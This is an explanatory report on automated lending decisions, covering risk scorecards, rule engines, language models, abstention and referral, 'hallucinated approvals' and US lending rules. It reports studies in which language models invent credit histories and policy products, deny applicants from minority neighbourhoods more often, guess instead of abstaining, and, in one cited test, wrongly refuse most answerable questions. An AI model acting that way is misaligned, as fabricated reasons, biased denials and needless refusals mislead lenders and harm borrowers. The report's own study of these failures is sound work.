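# Refusing to decide or always answering: unsupported approvals and missed borrowers in automated lending

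## How an automated lending decision works and how it can go wrong

Automated lending uses software to decide whether a person or company gets a loan, or to do most of the work before a human decides. It covers credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, instalment plans at shop checkouts and, increasingly, business loans. Fifty years ago, a US borrower typically applied in person at a bank, where a loan officer decided whether to lend and at what interest rate. Over the last twenty years, according to Coots, Bartlett and colleagues in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), much of that work moved online, and statistical models replaced much of the officer's judgment. At the US lending platform they audited, software approves and prices every personal loan with no human intervention.

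An automated lending system can err by approving someone who will not repay the loan or by rejecting someone who would have repaid it. Its designers can also have it pass doubtful cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. How much this helps depends on what causes the errors.

### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies to an online lender for a three-year, $10,000 loan. She enters her income, rent and employer, and the lender pulls her credit report.

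The software first checks whether the data is consistent, such as whether the applicant's stated income fits her bank deposits and whether her address matches the credit report. A well-documented example in mortgage lending is Desktop Underwriter, an automated underwriting system (AUS) run by Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders. An AUS checks an application against credit rules and a risk model and returns a recommendation. Desktop Underwriter's report to the lender can include "potential red flag" messages, which Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* describes as an aid to finding inconsistencies in the file. Checks like these catch contradictions but are much less effective against a false income that agrees with a forged payslip.

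Next comes the estimate of default risk, meaning the probability that she stops paying. One common method, logistic regression, adds up weighted facts about the applicant into a sum *s* and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Say the model starts everyone at −2.5, adds 0.6 for her high card balances and subtracts 0.5 for her long credit history. Then *s* is −2.4 and her estimated risk is about 8.3%.

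Real models use far more variables, sometimes thousands. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists Desktop Underwriter's inputs, which include late payments, the share of credit card limits in use, home equity, savings left after closing, and debt relative to income. These factors interact. A high debt-to-income ratio hurts an application most when other high-risk factors are present, and large savings can offset another weakness.

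Some lenders consider the size of a loss as well as its probability. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited uses a "cumulative loss rate". For each period of the loan, it multiplies the chance of default in that period by the balance still owed, less the amount the lender expects to recover. It then divides the sum of these results by the original loan amount. A default in the second month therefore counts for much more than one near the end of the loan.

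Then the software compares the estimate with a cutoff. If the lender approves everyone below 10%, the woman at 8.3% passes. A last set of rules may still stop the loan, for example if she is too young, asks for too much, or lives in a state where the lender has no licence. If no rule stops it, she gets an offer. Otherwise the lender denies the loan and tells her so.

Each step can fail separately. If the credit bureau has attached a stranger's late payment to her file, and the model adds 0.4 for it, her sum rises to −2.0 and her estimated risk to 11.9%. The lender then denies her because of the bureau's error, even though the model and the cutoff worked as designed.

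The risk estimate can also be wrong when the data are perfect. In a calibrated model, stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 8% of applicants rated at 8% should default. Coots and colleagues found that loans to Black borrowers earned the platform 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and that loans to women earned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. They traced the gaps partly to miscalibration, which overstated risk for women and understated it for Black borrowers. The evidence is a little indirect, because the lender withheld its own risk score and the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs. Their audit examined pricing, but the same error would also matter for approvals. If a lender rejected applicants with an estimated risk above 10%, a woman with a true risk of 9% and an estimate of 11% would be wrongly rejected.

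### Scorecards, rule engines and language models

"The algorithm" in a story about lending can mean any of three different things, and a lender may well use all three on one application.

A statistical scorecard reads structured data, such as balances, dates and payment records, and returns a number. US bank regulators reserve the word "model" for roughly this kind of tool. *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, the supervisor of US national banks) and two other agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Scorecards remain the core of consumer lending. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) requires a credit score for most loans the company buys. Affirm, which lends to shoppers at checkout, makes a new decision at every purchase. By January 2026,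 it was also using some customers' account balances and cash-flow trends in those decisions.

Newer scorecards can work very differently from the sum above. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), Affirm now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to learn from the order and timing of events in a credit history. The model has approved people whom the older models declined, including some with no standard credit score. It still counts as a scorecard here because it assesses risk from a credit record rather than reading a loan file and writing an opinion.

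A rule engine also reads structured data, but it applies fixed conditions and returns pass or fail. The regulators' guidance excludes deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model. Rules are easy to audit, but they exclude borrowers who narrowly miss a threshold. Desktop Underwriter can count a record of rent payments in a borrower's favour, but only if at least one borrower has rented for at least 12 months at $300 a month or more and meets one further condition, such as having no credit score. A tenant who has paid $290 a month on time for ten years gets no benefit from it. Lenders use rule engines nearly everywhere, usually combined with a scorecard, as in Desktop Underwriter. A loan can therefore come back "Approve/Ineligible", one of the four recommendations listed in Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, which means that the credit risk is acceptable but the loan breaks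 a rule about what Fannie Mae buys.

A language model reads and returns text. Its input can include things the other two cannot use, such as a policy manual or an account manager's comments. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a fairness audit built on real US mortgage applications, four small open models each returned a decision on one line and numbered reason codes on another. Every response fitted the format, which is convenient, but a well-formed answer can still be wrong. The format also has no place for a probability of default, so a lender would have no number on which to set a cutoff.

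Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, used a language model for a narrower task. Her prototype at Erste Bank in Austria extracts rules from the bank's 90-paragraph lending policy, then checks each corporate loan file against each rule. In 396 checks, covering 11 real applications and 36 rules, it marked 290 as compliant, 41 as formal policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant, 25 as missing information and 2 as needing human review. The model therefore gave no verdict in about 7% of checks, an option its instructions explicitly offered.

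How far language models have moved into actual loan decisions in 2026 is harder to pin down. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026), with data mostly to the end of 2025, found banks using generative AI mainly for productivity and customer service, with a human in the loop, though it expected that some might extend it to "material financial decisions". Later reports suggest that some already have:

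- In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that banks' use of AI had spread to credit underwriting, and that examiners were asking them to map it.
- In July, PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) described an agent from the vendor Tavant that writes a mortgage pre-approval letter from a single prompt.
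- By October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks were letting AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

These trade and news reports rely partly on vendors' claims, and "AI" in them may mean either a scorecard or a language model. Still, the OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for advanced AI that lists credit decisions among the uses to evaluate.

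US law requires lenders to give reasons for a denial, so a language model could have the more modest role of explaining decisions that other software makes. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested whether language models could rank the factors that drove a credit model's output. It concluded that they are best at putting into words a ranking that a standard statistical tool has already computed, and that they should not replace the tool.

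### Forced response and refusal

A forced-response system must approve or deny every application. With the single 10% cutoff above, for example, an applicant estimated at 9.9% is approved and one at 10.1% is denied, however uncertain the estimates are. The alternative is refusal, also called abstention, in which the system neither approves nor denies the application and leaves it to another process. A refusal that sends the application to a human underwriter is called a referral.

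In this report, "refusal" always means that the system withholds a decision, and "denial" always means that the lender turns the applicant down. This differs from everyday speech, where a bank that "refuses" someone has turned them down. The machine-learning literature uses the term "reject option" for withholding a decision, not for denying an applicant.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) uses credit scoring as an example and describes the simplest version, which needs two cutoffs. The system predicts a good borrower below the lower cutoff and a bad borrower above the higher one, and it labels cases in between for review. With cutoffs at 6% and 15%, a person reviews the woman's case both at 8.3% and at 11.9%, her score with the stranger's late payment on her file. The reviewer may notice that the late payment isn't hers. Under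 Fannie Mae's rules, checking that the data are accurate is part of a human underwriter's job on a mortgage.

Sousa and Cardoso point out that estimating a probability is harder than sorting cases into two groups, and that there is no straightforward way to choose the two cutoffs. Any choice of cutoffs also involves a trade-off, because withholding a decision in fewer cases generally means more errors among the decisions the system makes.

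Consumer loans can be decided without a person, as the audited platform shows, but mortgages are further from full automation. Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Wither AI* that US laws and regulators still focus on holding a human responsible.

### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. A forced-response system might sort them like this (the counts are again invented):

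| | Would repay (creditworthy) | Would default (not creditworthy) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 correct approvals | 50 false approvals |
| Denied | 100 missed approvals | 150 correct denials |

A lending system makes a false approval when it approves a borrower who then defaults, and a missed approval when it does not approve a borrower who would have repaid. Some experiments have no repayment data, so they count applicants as creditworthy if they meet a set of lending rules, and approvals as false if the rules forbid them. The two standards can give different results, since many people who don't meet a lending rule would have repaid. A hallucinated approval is a separate error, in which the system relies on a claim that the verified evidence does not support, whether or not the borrower repays.

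Three measures summarise the table:

- **Precision** is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy: 700 of 750, or 93.3%.
- **Recall** is the share of all creditworthy applicants who end up approved: 700 of 800, or 87.5%.
- **Coverage** is the share of applications that the system decides without a person. Under forced response it is 100%.

In practice a lender can fill in only the top row. Coots and colleagues had monthly repayments for 79,251 loans that the platform funded in 2019, but a loan that was never made has no repayment record. This problem, called selective labels, hides missed approvals in particular. A false approval eventually appears in the accounts as a loss, while a good borrower whom the lender denied goes elsewhere and leaves no such record.

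Many credit papers treat default as the positive class, because default is the event their models predict. Under that labelling, the system above has a recall of 75%, because it denied 150 of the 200 defaulters, and a precision of 60%, because 150 of its 250 denials went to defaulters. Its false positives are the 100 good borrowers it denied. If creditworthy borrowers are the positive class instead, the same decisions give a recall of 87.5%, and a false positive is a bad loan. From here on, positive means creditworthy, and figures from papers with the opposite labelling are converted to match. The exception is compliance screening, where a positive is a case that the software flags. When Voboril reports that her checker tends to over-flag and produce false positives, she means that it wrongly marks rules as breached or as exceptions, which is an error on the cautious side.

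Now let the same system withhold its decision on the 200 applicants nearest the cutoff:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the system | 625 | 25 |
| Withheld | 140 | 60 |
| Denied by the system | 35 | 115 |

Coverage falls to 80%. Precision among the automatic approvals rises to 96.2%, but part of that gain comes from moving 25 of the 50 false approvals to review, and the reviewers may approve them anyway. Recall is 78.1% before review, and its final value depends on what happens to the 140 good borrowers in the middle row. Forced response would have approved 75 of them at once and wrongly denied the other 65. The woman with the $10,000 application is one of the 75 if her credit report is right and one of the 65 if it contains the stranger's late payment, and the system has no way to distinguish the two cases. Should it withhold a decision on borderline cases like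 hers, and how much delay, review work and lost lending is that worth?

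## What makes an approval hallucinated

Neither "hallucination" nor "hallucinated approval" has a settled technical meaning. Researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations unrelated to the source text, and have since extended it to most kinds of fluent error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might not, because it is true.

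Some definitions are much broader. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output. In lending, that would cover every loan that unexpectedly went bad. The mortgage trade also uses the word loosely. In *AI Hallucinations*, an editorial for lenders, Liput applies it to output that is incorrect, made up or nonsensical, and lists wrong dates and unintended discrimination among the risks.

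### The working definition

An approval is hallucinated if it relies on a fact that the verified evidence contradicts or does not contain, whether or not the borrower later repays.

An approval rests on a claim if the lender's rules would no longer support the approval once the claim is removed. If a loan memo calls a nurse a doctor, but her verified salary qualifies her anyway, the memo contains a hallucination but the approval is still supported. "Verified" means that the evidence passed the checks the lender's policy requires. A forged payslip that passes those checks still supports the approval in this sense, though the lender has a fraud problem.

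Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination depends on three choices: what counts as true, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For a loan, the verified file counts as true, the model has access to the documents the lender loaded, and a payslip takes precedence over the application form.

The definition used here is stricter than theirs in one respect. They class a claim that nobody can check as "unknown", and not necessarily as a hallucination. That seems reasonable for an essay or a summary, but a lender that pays out based on an unknown income has treated that income as known. This report therefore counts an approval as hallucinated if it depends on a missing fact. America's Credit Unions' *Issues with AI* gives the hypothetical example of underwriting software that mistakes an applicant named Michael Baxter Jordan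 for the basketball player. An approval based on that mistake would be unsupported even if nothing in his file contradicted it.

### Support and repayment

Whether the evidence supported an approval and whether the borrower repaid are separate questions, which gives four cases:

| | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence supports the approval** | Sound approval | False approval, not hallucinated |
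| **Evidence does not support it** | Hallucinated approval that turned out well | Hallucinated and false approval |

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans. The evidence supports 950 of them, and 8% of those borrowers default, which is 76 people. The other 50 approvals rest on incomes that nobody verified, and 20% of those borrowers default, which is 10 people. (These figures are invented.)

An auditor who looked for hallucinated approvals among the 86 defaults would find 10 of the 50 and miss the 40 whose borrowers repaid. The other 76 defaults were on reasonable loans to people who lost a job, fell ill, or were simply among the 8%. Repayment doesn't justify the 40 approvals, because the system had no more information about those borrowers than about the 10 who defaulted. It will treat the next blank income field the same way.

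### An unverified income

Suppose the lender also requires the woman who wants to borrow $10,000 to keep her rent and debt payments, including those on the new loan, to no more than 40% of her verified monthly income. Those payments come to $1,800. She states an income of $5,000, which would put the ratio at 36%. But her payslip is missing and the link to her bank account failed, so the field for verified income is blank. The system copies her stated income into that field, calculates 36% and approves her.

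The approval needs an income of at least $4,500, and nothing in the file shows that she earns that much. If she earns $4,000, the true ratio is 45% and the lender's rule forbids the loan. If she earns $5,000, the system has given the same answer it would have given with a payslip. The approval is hallucinated in both cases, because the same file was missing the same evidence. It is also a silent decision, meaning a decision made when the necessary evidence was unavailable.

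A scorecard can make the same error as a language model if it fills blanks with the average income of past applicants. It would represent the evidence more accurately if it treated "income unknown" as a separate input. If that input added 0.3 to her sum, her estimated risk would rise from 8.3% to 10.9%, and the lender with a 10% cutoff would deny her. The evidence supports that denial, but she may well be a good borrower whom the lender has missed.

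Whether the approval is hallucinated also depends on the lender's policy. If the lender accepts stated income on loans this small, the approval is fully supported, and the only error in the record is that it lists the income as "verified".

Sometimes a fact missing from the application is available elsewhere. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic insurance applications built around this possibility. In one example, the insurer covers a shop only if its grocery area is under 5,000 square feet, and the application omits the area. Outside records show that the shop leases 8,000 square feet and uses a third of it, about 2,667 square feet, for groceries, so the correct answer is to accept. In a second version, no source gives the area, so the correct answer is to refer the case to a person.

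### Errors that look similar

An auditor can detect a hallucinated approval from a single file on the day of the decision. A miscalibrated risk estimate can also produce a bad approval, even when every fact in the file is right, but an auditor can discover the miscalibration only by comparing many estimates with their outcomes.

A misread document is harder to classify. Suppose the payslip shows $4,200 but the software reads $5,200. The software then calculates a ratio of 35% instead of 43%, and the approval rests on a figure that the evidence contradicts. The approval is therefore hallucinated, but the cause is a reading error. An option to refuse may not help much, because nothing in the file looks missing.

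When a model invents a policy rule, it misstates the lender's requirements, though its facts about the applicant may all be correct. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) found that two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Nano, recommended insurance products that weren't in the guidelines 58–66% of the time. They also asked the underwriter about details that mattered only for the invented products. Such inventions would count as hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' framework. In lending, it is more useful to call an approval under an invented rule a false approval by the rule-based standard, because checking the policy once settles the question for every applicant, while missing incomes have to be followed up individually.

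Finally, a system can make a sound decision and invent the explanation. A scorecard might approve the woman on verified facts, and a language model might then write a memo crediting her with ten years at an employer that appears nowhere in the file. The approval is still sound because the scorecard didn't rely on the memo.

Software can check whether a decision is supported separately from assessing its risk. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a design in which a second model compares every stated fact with the insurance submission and is instructed to withhold its approval unless all material claims are verifiable. The second model can do this without estimating the probability of loss, though it can also make mistakes.

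### Unsupported denials

Denials can lack support in the same way. When the credit bureau put a stranger's late payment on the woman's file, the resulting denial was wrong but followed from the lender's evidence. If the system had denied her for a late payment that appeared nowhere in her file, the denial would have been unsupported.

*Hidden in the Reasons*, the November 2026 audit of four small language models, suggests how easily this can happen. It built 8,373 pairs from 2023 mortgage applications that real lenders in five US states had denied. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions, but one kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, while the other substituted a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Each model judged both versions under four prompts, three of which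 warned against bias, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. It had to approve or deny each one, and justify any denial with one or more of the nine standard codes that US lenders report.

Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The prompt contained no credit score or credit history, but a model tuned for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of its denials for majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and in 45.9% for the matched White ones, counting only applicants it denied in both versions. Some of those applicants may have deserved denial anyway because of heavy debts, and the audit can't show whether the invented credit history led to a denial or was only used to explain it.

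The models' approvals were no better informed. Under the plain prompt, Mistral-7B approved about 79% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York without seeing a credit score for any of them. Lenders had denied all of these applications. The codes included "unverifiable information" and "incomplete application" only as grounds for denial, so no model could answer that it needed the credit report first.

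The researchers also compared the models' reasons with the lenders' using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct codes across the two. If a lender cites debt and credit history, and a model cites debt, collateral and insufficient cash, the lists share one of four codes, for a score of 0.25. Identical lists score 1. Average scores under the plain prompt ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, depending on the model, state and group.

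This agreement is poor, but it only roughly measures how much the models invented. Long lists of reasons lower the score even when they contain the right code, and the lowest-scoring model, Qwen2.5-7B, typically gave around five reasons. The lenders had also seen credit reports that the models hadn't. A model that cited credit history and happened to match the lender would score better without having any more evidence, much as a hallucinated approval can lead to a loan that is repaid.

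A lender's recorded reason is an imperfect standard. *Hidden in the Reasons* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis that found lenders gave the unspecified reason "Other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better on both counts.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models fill in missing information, instead of reporting that it is missing, partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential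 benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They propose a stated penalty for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This beats zero only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models of the time the scoring rules for a factual quiz. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

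Human ratings may have the same effect. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 599 people. Participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than true answers.

Some of this applies directly to lending. A test that accepts only "approve" or "deny" gives no credit for noticing that the payslip is missing. A guess is also more likely to be right on such a test than in a quiz about birthdays, since a coin toss between approving and denying is right half the time and a random birthday only about once in 365 tries. A lender that grades its system only on repayment would count the 40 lucky approvals in the invented portfolio above as fully correct.

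But a loan decision depends on a forecast as well as on facts. The woman's income is a fact, and without a payslip the right answer to what she earns is "I don't know." Nobody can know yet whether she will repay, so the right answer to that is a probability, and even a perfectly calibrated lender will lose money on some loans with an 8% risk of default. The argument therefore applies better to the factual claims behind a decision than to the forecast.

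Lending also has built-in penalties for bad approvals. If a lender earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a default, then *L* is 6, and approving is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 85.7%. Denial scores zero, just as "I don't know" does in the penalised quiz. A forced-response system tuned for profit will therefore tend to deny uncertain applicants, and because of selective labels, the lender won't find out how many of them would have repaid. In that setting, the scoring problem leads more to missed approvals than to hallucinated ones.

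Better scoring would not remove every unsupported approval either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can give wrong answers by confidently repeating common misconceptions, as well as by guessing. Models can also fail to refer cases even when a test counts referral as correct. Richardson and colleagues used such a test, and GPT-5.2 with a single prompt referred only 57% of the cases whose decisive fact was unavailable.

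Too much caution is also a problem, because a system that refused every application would make no hallucinated approvals but would never lend. Nahar and colleagues cite a factual test in which the model with the lowest hallucination rate, a version of Llama 3.1, wrongly refused to answer 57% of the questions that had an answer.

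## The ways a lending system can withhold a decision, and what the law requires

A lending system that won't guess an applicant's missing income can refer the application to an underwriter, ask the applicant for a payslip, return no score, or leave the application pending. All four withhold a decision, but they leave the next step to different people, and each can result in a denial that nobody deliberately made.

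| | What the applicant experiences | Who acts next | When it becomes a denial in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Referral** | A wait, and perhaps questions from a person | The lender's underwriter | The underwriter denies the loan, or the lender chooses not to review it |
| **Request for information** | A message listing what is missing | The applicant | The applicant doesn't reply in time |
| **No score** | Often nothing at first | The lender, which needs another way to assess the risk | The lender has no other way and treats a blank as a fail |
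| **Pending** | Silence | Nobody in particular | The applicant gives up or borrows elsewhere |

Requesting the payslip suits her case best, because she can get it, and without it an underwriter would have no more information about her income than the software had. Referral to an underwriter makes more sense when the file is complete but someone needs to weigh the facts or notice that one looks wrong, such as a late payment that belongs to someone else.

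A system may return no score because the applicant's credit history is too thin for its model, or because the model doesn't cover that type of loan. A missing score isn't evidence of high risk, but if the next program passes only scores above 620 and treats a blank as a fail, the applicant is automatically denied.

Missed borrowers are hardest to count when the lender leaves their applications pending. If an applicant waits three weeks, gives up and withdraws, US rules don't require the lender to send her a notice, and its records show a withdrawal. If she would have repaid, she is a missed borrower who isn't counted among the denials.

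### What "refer" means on a US mortgage

US mortgage lenders have worked with automated referrals for decades, but the word "refer" doesn't mean the same thing in every system.

Withholding a decision comes closest to its everyday meaning at the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages against default. Lenders must run nearly all FHA loans through a statistical model called TOTAL, which they reach through automated underwriting systems. *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from the FHA's parent department, HUD, lists the model's two possible results. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, apart from some exceptions. "Refer" means that a human underwriter qualified under the FHA's rules must underwrite it. The lender may not accept or deny an FHA loan solely on TOTAL's assessment, so the model has no result that amounts to a denial.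 Under the exceptions, a loan rated "Accept" can also go to a human underwriter. In 2013, for example, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* told lenders to downgrade some accepted loans to "Refer" by hand, including energy-efficient mortgages for borrowers with a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43%.

Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter has a result called "Refer with Caution", which is an unfavourable assessment of the loan's risk and much closer to a denial than its name suggests. Fannie Mae's 2023 text, reproduced in Homebuyer.com's *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, describes these loans as having a "greater risk of serious delinquency" than approved ones. If the data are accurate, the lender cannot sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a Desktop Underwriter loan.

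The lender should then check the income, assets and debts it entered, look for errors in the credit report, and ask whether something unusual explains serious past problems. It can correct the data and resubmit the application. If the result doesn't change, the text permits but does not require the lender to underwrite the loan manually, provided that Fannie Mae buys manually underwritten loans of that type.

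It also has a financial reason not to. A lender that sells a mortgage promises that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules, and may have to buy the loan back if that promise is false. Desktop Underwriter approvals can come with a limited waiver of some of these promises. According to Fannie Mae, a loan that the lender underwrites manually after a "Refer with Caution" doesn't qualify for the waiver, even if errors in the credit report caused the result. The stranger's late payment could therefore leave a mortgage lender with less legal protection, as well as take up an underwriter's time.

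Freddie Mac, the other large government-backed mortgage buyer, runs a system called Loan Product Advisor, whose unfavourable result is "Caution". Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* tells lenders that this "is not rejection" but a "redirection". According to Freddie Mac's *Run with Opportunity*, the system can assess an applicant's cash flow from a report on their accounts, even if they have no credit score, and may then change a "Caution" to an "Accept" without an underwriter having to exercise any judgment.

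When an underwriter does take over, the rules still limit their judgment. Under Freddie Mac's *Underwriting Reminders for LPA Caution Risk Class Mortgages*, a lender that can't document extenuating circumstances for an applicant's past credit problems must conclude that the applicant mismanaged their money. Someone who missed payments during a hospital stay and has lost the paperwork gets the same finding as someone who overspent. Like the system that copied a stated income into the verified field, the underwriter has to treat an unknown fact as known, though here the error makes denial more likely.

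Both companies also distinguish high-risk loans from loans their systems can't assess. Fannie Mae has a separate recommendation, "Out of Scope", for loans that Desktop Underwriter can't evaluate. Under the 2017 text of Freddie Mac's *5102.2*, a loan goes to manual underwriting if the system returns a status of invalid, ineligible or incomplete, and also after most "Caution" results. An underwriter's queue can therefore contain risky applicants, unusual properties and incomplete applications, so the default rate among referred loans is a poor guide to the risk of any one of these groups.

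Whether the lender does manual underwriting matters more to an applicant than the label. If it doesn't, "Refer with Caution" works as a denial, and the combined system is close to forced response. Eligibility for manual underwriting also changes. In November 2026, Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* announced new requirements for manually underwritten loans sold from February 22, 2027, including revised minimum credit scores and savings.

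### Deadlines and reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, implements the Act and sets the timetable for decisions. The regulation applies whether a person or a program makes the decision.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. The section makes no exception for applications waiting for an underwriter, so referring an application to one doesn't extend the deadline. A lender also can't delay the start of the 30 days by never ordering the credit report, because Regulation B's definition of a completed application requires "reasonable diligence" in collecting the information.

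If an application lacks information the applicant can supply, the lender must either decide and notify the applicant or send a written notice of incompleteness within 30 days of receiving the application. The notice must list the missing information, set a reasonable period for supplying it, and warn that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application.

Suppose the woman applies on March 1 without her payslip. The lender may wait until March 31 to send the notice, and might give her until April 14 to reply. If she replies that day, the lender has another 30 days, until May 14. By then she has waited 74 days for a decision on a $10,000 loan, and the lender has met every deadline. If she misses April 14, the lender owes her nothing more under the notification rules. It hasn't formally denied her and doesn't have to give her reasons. If the payslip arrives on April 15, the lender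 may process it or make her start again, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

The lender could also deny her immediately and give "incomplete application" as the reason. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows this only if the lender lacks sufficient data for a decision. If the rest of the file is enough to decide the case, the lender must give the real reason for a denial. Here the lender lacks sufficient data because it can't apply its 40% rule without her income. If it also denied everyone with a recent bankruptcy, and she had one, the letter would have to name the bankruptcy even though her payslip was missing.

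This is almost the distinction that a well-designed refusal rule needs. A blank field should stop the decision if and only if its value could change the answer. But under the regulation, the test only determines which reason a lender may give for a denial. It doesn't require the lender to ask for the payslip before denying her.

After any denial, the lender must give the consumer either the specific reasons or notice of the right to request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. "You did not reach our qualifying score" isn't specific enough, and "our system referred your application" presumably wouldn't be either. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, language models cited credit history without having seen any, and a lender could not use that as a reason for denial.

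Referring an application to a person changes which reasons the lender must give for a denial. The CFPB comment describes a "gray band" of applications whose scores are too weak for automatic approval but too strong for automatic denial, so a person decides. The woman's 8.3% falls in that band under the earlier cutoffs of 6% and 15%. If the underwriter denies her, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the underwriter's review. If she had scored 5% and the underwriter had still denied her, the reasons would come from the review alone. A lender must therefore be able to explain an applicant's score even when the scorecard didn't settle the application.

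A lender has these duties even if it doesn't call its decision a denial. If it evaluates someone's details during an informal prequalification and tells them it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, it has denied an application. A lender whose online assistant gives the same answer would seem to have the same duties.

Businesses get weaker protection. For those with revenue above $1 million, the lender must report its decision within a "reasonable time", and must give written reasons only if the business asks within 60 days. Thirty days always counts as reasonable, but the rule sets no outer limit.

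The 2026 amendments to Regulation B didn't change the 30-day deadline, the notice of incompleteness or the duty to give reasons, all of which are still in the CFPB's examination manual for July 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*. The amendments, which the bureau issued in April, concern discrimination and removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. A referral rule that left far more Black applicants than White ones waiting might once have failed that test, but the CFPB now says that such claims can't be brought under the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group sued over the changes in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations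 representing them.

Two less prominent changes affect what outsiders can learn. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a second rule, which dropped denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders have to report. In May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau also withdrew a 2022 circular telling lenders that an algorithm's complexity didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons for its decisions. The regulation contains no such excuse either, so lenders still have to give those reasons.

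### What bank supervisors and mortgage buyers expect

From 2011, US banks managed their scorecards under a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve replaced it on April 17, 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which covers how banks develop, test and monitor models. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

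The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. It covers the scorecard that estimates the woman's risk, but not a language model that reads her file and decides whether to refer her. Even for the scorecard, the OCC says that the guidance is unenforceable and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

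Banks are still expected to control their use of language models, even though the guidance excludes them. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, banks should use their own risk management to determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC's later framework for examiners provides some of the missing guidance.

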